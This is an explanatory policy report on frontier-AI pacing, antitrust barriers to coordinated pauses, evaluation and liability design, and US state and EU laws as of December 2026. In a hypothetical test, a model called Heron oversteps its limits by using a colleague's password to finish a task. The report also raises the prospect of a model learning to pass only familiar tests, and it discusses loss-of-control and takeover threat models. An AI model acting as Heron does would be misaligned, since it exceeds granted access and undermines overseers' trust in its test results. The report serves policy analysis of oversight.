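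Gan does not estimate how well the audits would work. The model also leaves out the "Race to the Top", in which a careful company influences what its rivals do. The 27% is therefore an estimate of what restraint achieves when rivals respond only to the danger and their chances of winning. A company that persuades others to copy it could achieve more.

### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

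If restraint works much better when every company joins in, the obvious next step is for companies to agree on it, but in the United States that agreement might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But a few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them.

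An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example of the second kind. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause looks much like one, because competing companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. A court might accept that AI is different, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the agreement, but companies could not count on that.

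Even under the rule of reason, courts might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was bad in their profession.

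One economic argument favours treating a pause differently from an ordinary cartel. A cartel usually restricts supply to raise prices, whereas in Gan's model a common rule moves computing power from capability research to customers, who can then get more service from existing models. But customers would also wait longer for better models, and Gan does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

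A company's lawyers may advise against an agreement even if they don't expect to lose in court. A lawsuit could last for years, and the company could have to pay three times the damage it caused. Customers might bring class actions, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, an earlier paper by Felstead, argues that fear of legal action can deter useful cooperation even when the fear is unfounded. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

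Besides pausing, companies can cooperate by testing each other's models, sharing accident reports, exchanging alignment methods, pooling computing power for safety research and agreeing on technical standards. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that year. These measures do not directly limit output, but exchanging commercially sensitive information can still raise antitrust concerns. They can spread good methods, but they leave each company free to race.

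### Four ways to organise a pause

*Coordinated pausing* describes how a pause might work. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and holds back related research. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. The developer and outside investigators then study the dangerous capability and add safeguards, and work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold. Unlike a general moratorium, the pause affects only certain models and begins only after a failed test.

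Alaga and Schuett compare four versions of the scheme. The last column of the table gives Felstead's view of the antitrust risk.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together | High |
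| Mutual auditor | An auditor that works for all of them | The auditor | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still present |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator | Largely absent |

Voluntary pausing is close to what companies already do and is the easiest version of pausing to arrange, but Alaga and Schuett prefer any other version. A single developer that refuses to take part may cause severe harm, and a developer that tests its own model can choose tests the model will pass.

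Under a pausing agreement, companies sign a contract with penalties for breaking it. A developer would still be tempted to continue its work and pay the fine if it expected its lead over competitors to be worth more. Alaga and Schuett doubted that companies would sign such a contract at all.

They considered a mutual auditor especially promising. Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, which tests everyone's models, tells the other companies when one fails, and decides when work can resume. This gives every company the same tests and thresholds. But the companies would have to trust one organisation with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars. If they used several auditors instead, a developer that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause in order to catch up.

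Felstead thinks separate contracts with an auditor are easier to defend under antitrust law than a direct agreement between rivals, but not clearly legally safe, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that make a pause more likely to hold are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that the companies had made an anticompetitive agreement.

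A law that required developers to stop at defined thresholds would remove most of the antitrust risk, because companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could take a smaller step by explaining when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. They have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* also suggests that Congress could adapt existing laws that protect joint research and information sharing.

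Companies have asked for more than guidance. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies were trying to protect their own position. Chen reports that 26 state attorneys general, from both parties, urged Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding the leading companies from competition.

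That suspicion is reasonable, because a pause designed by the leaders could preserve their lead, and they could use the same meetings to discuss prices or customers. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and recommends a narrow one, with conditions that stop companies from using safety as a cover for collusion. The accord has already raised this problem on a small scale, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

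### Progress that rivals cannot see

Even a lawful agreement would depend on each company knowing what the others were doing. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when it trains one or uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research. A company could stop releasing models and continue to advance in private. Its rivals might learn of this only when it started releasing models again with a large lead.

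According to Gan's formulas, a developer could gain a large advantage by secretly diverting a small share of its computing power. Under the common rule that is best for the three developers jointly, each spends 0.06% of its computing power on capability research and finishes the takeoff period in 69 months. If one secretly raised its share to 1%, it would finish about 23 months earlier, and its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33% to about 74%. To catch this, an inspector would have to notice a diversion of less than 1% of the company's computing power.

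A looser agreement is less fragile. Under the rule that delays completion by only a year, each developer spends 7.7% on capability research. A developer that secretly doubled its share would finish less than five months early and raise its chance of winning to about 42%. This rule would reduce the risk much less, but a developer would have to cheat more to gain much of an advantage, which might make the cheating easier to detect.

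Secrecy can undermine an agreement even if nobody cheats, because a company that cannot check on its rivals may speed up if it suspects that they already have. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The Anthropic Institute's essay says that several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

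Whistleblowers could reveal some violations, and an auditor with access to every company's models could find more. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any commitment on the pace of development. The accord's auditors could in principle do similar work, but they report to the board of the company they audit, so a rival deciding whether to slow down may never see their findings.

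## What would an evaluation requirement and a safety standard consist of?

The White House accord let each company decide which models to check, how thoroughly, and what to do about a bad result. A law that requires evaluation has to settle those questions in advance, including for companies that may dislike the answers. To show how many decisions that takes, this section follows an imagined model called Heron, which a large US developer is about to finish training. Heron's test results are fictional, but many of the rules in the example come from proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June 2026.

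### One model's path to release

The law must first specify which models it covers. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Heron has 400 billion weights and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, so it needed about 4.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer also meets the revenue or spending threshold, so the law applies.

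A regulator can count calculations before anyone has tested the model, but the count is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, then in a little over two years another company could match Heron without crossing the threshold. Anthropic therefore wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and thinks a threshold based on capability may eventually make more sense.

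Testers then examine Heron's dangerous abilities, the safeguards around it and its conduct. To measure ability, they run the novice experiment described earlier, with a harmless stand-in for a biological attack. Without Heron, 10% of novices complete the main steps, compared with 35% of those using a version of Heron that never refuses. This rise of 25 percentage points exceeds the 15 that the rule allows, so Heron needs safeguards. To test those, experts try to get forbidden answers past its filters. To test conduct, the testers put Heron to work in a simulated company and check whether it oversteps its permissions.

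Anthropic's proposal covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) has a similar list that also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear threats.

The rule also has to specify how hard testers must try. Suppose Heron has a 5% chance of breaking into a particular test server on each attempt. A tester who lets it try once will probably see it fail, but one who lets it try 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A developer that wants to pass could therefore choose a short test without falsifying anything. To prevent this, the rule can fix the number of attempts, the time and the tools, and require testers to use a version of Heron without refusal training. Testing the finished product with its filters shows what an ordinary user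 could do, but not what a thief could do with copied weights, because the filters are not copied with them.

Someone must then decide what counts as a pass. Suppose experts make 300 attempts to get past Heron's filters and all of them fail. With 95% confidence, that rules out only success rates above 1%. If users made 100,000 similar attempts after release, as many as 1,000 might still succeed. More attempts would narrow the uncertainty, but no experiment can determine how many successes are acceptable. METR (2025) makes that decision a separate step in an example safety framework for a hypothetical developer, which draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The developer identifies a risk, analyses it, and then decides whether to accept it.

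In Anthropic's proposal, the developer runs its own tests and an independent evaluator reviews them. The evaluator can use the company's most capable models, read the unredacted risk report and question the staff. It then publishes its own view of the report, including any disagreement about how dangerous the models are.

Heron's filters pass, but it fails the conduct test because it sometimes uses a colleague's password to finish a task in the simulated company. The rule could require the developer to fix the fault and test again, limit Heron to vetted customers, withhold it from release, or even stop using it internally. The developer chooses to retrain it. The evaluator then needs a new test, because Heron may have learned to behave well only in the old one.

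After Heron passes and goes on sale, customers connect it to new tools, the developer updates it, and attackers find new tricks. Anthropic would therefore require developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and to publish an assessment of all their models every six months. In extreme cases, the government could restrict a model already in use. These measures suit a model that runs on its developer's own computers. But a developer cannot observe incidents once it has published a model's weights, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's proposal of the same name.

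If the procedure started only when the developer wanted to sell Heron, the model might already have been in use inside the company for months. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his November essay, called for a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally.

### How large a penalty has to be

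In the two-developer game, a fine above 25.4 made care the better choice whatever the rival did, if the regulator always imposed it. But real regulators miss some violations. If they catch half, the fine has to exceed 50.8 for the expected loss to exceed 25.4.

A rule that applies only at release needs a larger fine, because only the developer that wins the race can be fined. When both developers are hasty, each wins half the time, so the fine must be twice as large.

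| Share of violations caught | Fine needed if it applies to any hasty developer | Fine needed if it applies only to a hasty winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25.4 | 50.8 |
| 50% | 50.8 | 101.6 |
| 25% | 101.6 | 203.2 |
| 10% | 254 | 508 |

Many of these fines exceed the prize of 100, and a company that has just lost the race may be unable to pay them. This is a reason to inspect companies during training, when inspectors can catch losers as well as winners, and to let regulators block a release, which takes away the prize whether or not the company can pay. Anthropic proposes fines that grow with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, so that a rich developer cannot treat them as an ordinary business expense.

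A requirement also makes it less of a disadvantage to take time over safety. If mandatory tests delay both developers equally, each still wins half the time. The race is worth 49 to each developer if both take care and 45 if both rush, so both still gain from the rule unless the delay reduces the prize's value by more than about 8%. At Gan's discount rate of 3% a year, that would take a delay of nearly three years. A developer that waited alone would lose far more, because its rival would use the time to pull ahead.

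In practice, tests will delay some developers more than others. An understaffed agency may keep one company waiting longer than another, and a developer outside the law's reach will not have to wait.

### Publish, audit, approve or sue

The same tests can support very different laws. The mildest would require developers to publish their results but let them decide whether to release the model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the case for starting this way. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may expose the public to serious harm. Disclosure produces evidence for better rules later, which is one purpose of the law California passed in 2025.

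A publication requirement is also quick to introduce, because companies already write safety frameworks and reports that a law could use as templates. But Khan objects that a developer would write the framework, report on its own compliance and decide what to leave out, and suggests that the developer also give the regulator an unredacted copy. Publication deters a hasty developer only if customers, investors or employees then punish it.

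Independent audits make violations more likely to be caught, so a smaller fine can deter them. If auditors raised the share of violations caught from 50% to 90%, the necessary fine in the two-developer game would fall from 51 to about 28. But the company usually chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, especially when the stakes are high, and that the industry could pay for them through a common fund.

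Khan doubts that enough qualified auditors exist. With only about five frontier developers, government staff might be able to do the work sooner and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Khan also notes that the audits OpenAI proposes would check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could comply fully and still be dangerous.

Requiring government approval before release goes further, because the model stays off the market until it passes. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compares frontier AI with cars, aeroplanes and medicines, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers are careless. It calls for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a new design meets safety rules before airlines can carry passengers in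 it, and the FAA can ground the aircraft if a fault appears later. Drug companies also have to present evidence from clinical trials before they can sell a new medicine.

The comparison with aircraft is weakest on predictability. Engineers can calculate how often most parts of an aircraft will fail, and they know what the aircraft is for. Nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose AI model, and its developer may change the model within weeks.

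Medicines also differ from AI models in other ways. A drug on trial normally endangers only the volunteers who take it, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers before the public could use the model involved. According to Amodei, a typical medicine takes seven to eight years to pass through the US or European approval system. A frontier model would be obsolete long before then. Amodei wants to speed up approval for medicines too.

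Approval also depends on a competent and independent regulator. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, after the FAA had left much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees.

Liability makes a company pay for damage after it has caused it. Suppose the winner of the two-developer game has to pay damages if its system causes a disaster. Haste is the better choice whatever its rival does unless the damages exceed about 329, and care becomes the better choice whatever its rival does only above about 552. A court could easily justify such an award, since the disaster costs the public 10,000. But a company that owns only 300 can pay no more than that, so it would still choose haste.

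Liability works better for smaller, more frequent harms than for catastrophes, because companies can afford to compensate the victims. Khan writes that a court case after a catastrophe comes too late to undo the damage. Amodei, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, wants liability as well as regulation. Under his proposal, AI companies would remain responsible for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had obeyed the regulations. A written standard could still help a court decide what reasonable care would have been.

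### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from Congress

OpenAI published its plan on 2 June, and Anthropic followed eight days later. Both companies want safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and stronger security for model weights. They disagree about who should be able to stop a release.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main outside check | Government evaluation before release | Regular review by an independent evaluator |
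| Power to stop a release | None; evaluators only recommend changes | Several options for blocking or deterring it |
| If evaluators run out of time | The developer may release the model | The agency may treat it as a violation |
| State laws on frontier safety | Federal law would replace them | They remain unless federal law is at least as strong |

The government evaluator in OpenAI's plan is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI would make CAISI's evaluation mandatory for the most capable models once the center had enough staff and expertise. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded. Certified outside assessors would also examine developers periodically, including their internal use of AI.

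Khan focuses on the deadline, which CAISI is most likely to miss when several companies finish models at once. The companies could then release those models without a completed evaluation. A bill in the House of Representatives implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, but Khan expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts whom AI companies can pay much more. A limited extension would give CAISI more time without allowing it to delay a model indefinitely.

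Anthropic proposes giving the government more power but tries to limit how officials could use it. In one option, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as an inadequate evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own judgement of the risk. It might also have to persuade a court before acting. These limits would make it harder for a government to punish a company for political reasons, but they would make the agency depend on evaluators to recognise the danger.

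In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had prepared from this plan. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the procedure. An evaluator that found a severe danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to block the model if it might cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

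By the end of November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as public release. The draft bill had mainly concerned releases and would have stopped other federal agencies from suspending a model's development or internal use.

Each company has an interest in its own version. Under its plan, OpenAI would face one set of frontier safety rules instead of several, and no federal official could veto its products. Khan warns that Congress might abolish the state laws years before CAISI was ready to replace them.

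Anthropic already publishes risk reports and employs outside evaluators, so a law requiring both would burden it less than rivals that do neither. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), Karpf pointed out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Scientific American had reported in June that Anthropic called for the option of a pause days after confidentially filing to go public, and that the timing led some researchers to suspect a business strategy.

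A rule that serves a company's interests may still be good, but the parts that favour the company deserve a close look. These include OpenAI's automatic permission to release and Anthropic's proposed evaluation rules, which closely resemble Anthropic's own practices.

### From a research finding to a legal duty

Writing a law that requires developers to test for biological risk takes much less time than turning that requirement into something an inspector can check. For the novice experiment, researchers would first have to show that a model can help people complete dangerous tasks. Other teams would then repeat the experiment to find out how much the result depends on the novices' education, the time they have and the instructions they receive. Researchers could use these findings to develop a test method that produces roughly the same result in different laboratories.

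A standards committee would then write the method down as a safety standard, with rules on who may run the test and what records they must keep. Companies could follow the standard voluntarily. Following it would become a legal duty if a law required it, or close to one if the law treated companies that followed the standard as having complied with the law.

Many international technology standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Experts from companies, universities and governments draft them, and national standards bodies vote on the drafts. This often takes about three years. The joint standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how organisations should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. A company can be certified under it without proving that any particular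 model is safe.

In the European Union, the Commission can ask European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that support a law. Once the Commission formally accepts a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to have met the corresponding legal duty. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its method meets the duty. In 2023, the Commission requested standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but the standards committees missed that deadline. Those standards mostly concern risky uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can use the Code of Practice until standards for those models exist.

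The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, develops measurement methods and voluntary guidance. It published a general framework for managing AI risks in 2023 but has no power to punish companies that ignore the framework. OpenAI wants Congress to give CAISI a larger role, writing methods for testing AI, certifying assessors and evaluating frontier models itself.

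Whoever writes the tests strongly influences what the law achieves. OpenAI suggests that CAISI work with frontier developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, but warns that a neutral law based on tests designed by industry would be "in effect, an industry regime". To reduce that danger, CAISI could publish its methods, have independent experts check them and keep the final decision for itself.

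Standards can specify a process or an outcome. "Have outside experts attack the model for 500 hours" is a process standard. An inspector can easily check that the experts did the work, but finding no fault does not prove the model is safe. "Fewer than one attack in 10,000 may succeed" is an outcome standard, which is closer to what the public wants. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 30,000 attempts without a success, and future attackers might use methods the experts had not tried.

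Standards tend to lag behind the technology because research has to come first and committees need time to agree, while companies keep releasing new generations of models. Even agreeing on a definition can take years. Khan cites a 2022 US law that requires companies to report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

Lawmakers can write a lasting duty into law and let an agency update the test methods. This is faster than passing a new law each time, although a US agency changing a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons. Those steps take time, but they make it harder for companies to shape the rule in private.

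### What research and rules supply to each other

Technical safety work provides the test methods and safeguards that a requirement needs, and it can make the requirement easier to enforce. Suppose researchers make careful development faster, so that a hasty developer beats a careful one 60% of the time instead of 80%. The most a developer can gain from haste then falls from 25.4 to 5.8. If regulators catch half of violations, the fine needed to deter haste falls from 51 to about 12. Companies also have less reason to lobby against the rule.

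Research that only reduces the danger can make developers more tempted to rush, so a fine that was barely large enough to deter them may stop working. A fine well above the minimum avoids this problem. A rule that also sets the level of care can prevent developers from giving up the whole safety gain for speed.

Rules can help research in return. A developer that cannot sell a model until it passes a test has a commercial reason to pay for safeguards that work. Researchers can learn from incident reports which faults occur outside the laboratory, and evaluators with legal access can study models that companies would otherwise keep private. A testing requirement also creates demand for research on cheaper tests, since every covered developer has to pay for testing. The requirement cannot guarantee that the research succeeds, and a badly chosen test may encourage developers to improve their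 scores instead of reducing the danger.

### Limits on speed

Under a safety rule, Heron can go on sale as soon as it passes its tests, and its developer can start on a more capable successor the same day. A speed rule would limit how fast capability advances, even if every model passes. Noahpinion, an economics blog, says the main dispute about pacing is whether to restrict the use of AI to design better AI.

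Three of Amodei's five November principles are risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, who would help enforce the other principles. The remaining two concern speed. Amodei fears that AI systems may soon be able to build their successors without people understanding or guiding the work, so he would impose a waiting period before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future ones.

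The remaining principle is to control how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises this as a set of capability thresholds, beyond which a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security. This resembles the pacing behaviour in Fudenberg and Koh's game, in which capability advances only as far as safety allows. In their game the boundary between safe and dangerous capability is known, but a regulator would have to work out where it lay.

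Anthropic has begun to follow a weaker version voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January. Parekh adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and that Amodei calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

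Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. The article does not quote anyone at Anthropic giving that reason, but it fits Amodei's argument for legislation, which is that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

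In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months. These figures overstate the delay, because a company can continue its research with the previous model while it waits. But a wait also gives evaluators time to find faults in a model before it helps build the next one.

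### Domestic pacing and a limit on risk

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan used, published more detailed options in *How to pace the US frontier* a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. The group describes them as tentative. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which frontier developers could use their computing power only to serve outside customers. They would still earn money from existing models but could not train new ones.

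A longer-lasting rule could divide each company's computing power by use. The project suggests at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would be tempted to label ordinary research as safety research, and an inspector might struggle to tell them apart. The project would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code from the safety share, so a company that used it for capability research would be paying for work its rivals could use.

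Some capability research would still get past the restrictions, and the project assumes that it would be equivalent to another 5% of computing power. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe was 40% when all three developers spent 5% on capability research, and 52% when they spent 10%. The 10% case is the closer match, but in it safety research received only 5% of computing power, so a 25% share should bring the probability below 52%.

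An alternative rule would let companies use an AI system for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get access to a model before it helped build its successors. The rule would have the largest effect if AI systems were rapidly improving each other and little effect otherwise, so people who doubt that rapid self-improvement is coming might also accept it.

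The project's preferred option, if government can run it well, limits risk directly. Several outside assessors would examine each company's safety case and estimate the chance that its activities over a given period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. If the average estimate exceeded a legal limit, the company would have to change its plans. It could slow down, use a safer design, monitor its models more closely or stop using a model that had misbehaved. This gives the company a reason to choose the safest method, which a limit on computing power does not.

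The project assumes the most dangerous stage of AI development would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of takeover. It suggests a safety-case regime in the United States could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. With three frontier companies, it puts the average risk at roughly 1% a month. These figures are illustrative guesses, and Gan took the 75% from the same group, so Gan's calculation is not independent support for the project's.

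A monthly limit does not fix the total risk, so a regime that lengthens the dangerous stage must also make each month much safer. If each of three companies ran an independent 1% risk every month, the total risk would reach 40% after about 17 months. Over 30 months it would reach about 60%, and keeping it at 40% would require cutting each company's average monthly risk to nearly 0.6%.

The project acknowledges that even a 1% risk is enormous, noting that the FAA allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times that limit per hour, and the failure in question could permanently disempower humanity.

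A risk limit also depends heavily on the assessors. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use the assessors' discretion to punish a company it disliked. The project considers limits on computing power harder to abuse, because an inspector can check how a company used its machines without anyone having to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. It recommends trying all of these measures before they are urgently needed, beginning with a rule that reserves 5% to 20% of computing power for safety research.

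## What do laws require as of December 2026?

By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on the most capable AI models. All four make developers disclose how they manage severe risks. The EU also makes them test their models, and Illinois will make the largest developers pay for a yearly audit. None of the four requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. China requires approval for public chatbots, but mainly to control their content. The US federal government tests models only if developers agree.

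CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison that runs to June 2026, found a rough consensus forming around published safety frameworks. Governments still disagreed about definitions and which companies to cover.

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
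| Training threshold, in calculations | 10²⁵, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Annual revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Testing | Required | As the developer's framework provides | As the developer's framework provides | As the developer's framework provides |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
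| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | No | No | No |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The European Union

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold case by case, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains.

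Heron, the imagined model from the previous section, took 4.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, so its developer would have to comply before selling it in Europe. Heron would not be a frontier model under the three state laws. With its 400 billion weights, it would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens of text, instead of 20 trillion, to reach their threshold.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold. It must test the model with standardised methods, including deliberate attacks, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

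The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into more specific steps. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the Code has a recognised way to show that it obeys the Act. Its safety chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, and in most cases bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to both.

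Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they themselves judge its remaining risks acceptable. They send the AI Office their reasoning but do not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

The Commission can intervene afterwards by demanding source code and model weights, appointing independent experts or running its own evaluations, according to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026). It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Mills notes that the EU has not specified which test methods would satisfy the Act, so a developer and the Commission could disagree about whether a test was good enough. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since 2 August 2026, which is too recent to show how strictly it will use its powers.

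### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the model for the New York and Illinois laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Davis Polk, *New York Joins California*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with a law that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step further because it requires audits.

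All three laws are about "catastrophic risk". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison, gives the shared definition: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

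- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

Any company that trains a model past the threshold must publish a short report before releasing it, covering matters such as the model's intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk before each release. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train an equally capable model under much lighter duties.

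Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* lists what a framework must cover, including independent assessments, internal governance, security for unreleased weights and incident response plans. But each developer chooses its own tests and sets its own risk thresholds, and no state official has to agree that the thresholds are strict enough.

The laws partly cover internal deployment. According to *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary by the legislative tracking service LegiScan, frameworks in Illinois must address the risks of using a model inside the company. Large developers must also send the state a quarterly summary of those risks, and California has a similar rule. The public may learn little from these summaries, but a state agency should at least hear about a dangerous model before its developer sells it.

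California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers. Illinois requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), which is a weakness because the law relies on companies to report their own problems.

From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid copying or restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

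These audits could reveal that a company had skipped tests it promised to run. But a company with a lax framework could still pass, as it could under the audits OpenAI proposed. Latham & Watkins also expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

California and New York both considered stricter rules than they enacted. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the bill would have required safety procedures before training, annual audits, and the ability to shut a model down fully, and it would have imposed larger penalties. New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025)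 praised that version for barring companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

### How large the fines are

In the two-developer game, where the prize was worth 100, a fine had to exceed 25.4 to deter a developer from rushing regardless of what its rival did. If winning a real race were worth $10 billion, the equivalent fine would be $2.54 billion. The maximum fine for a single violation in California is $1 million. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, which is still well below the equivalent fine. The EU's power to withdraw a model may be a stronger deterrent.

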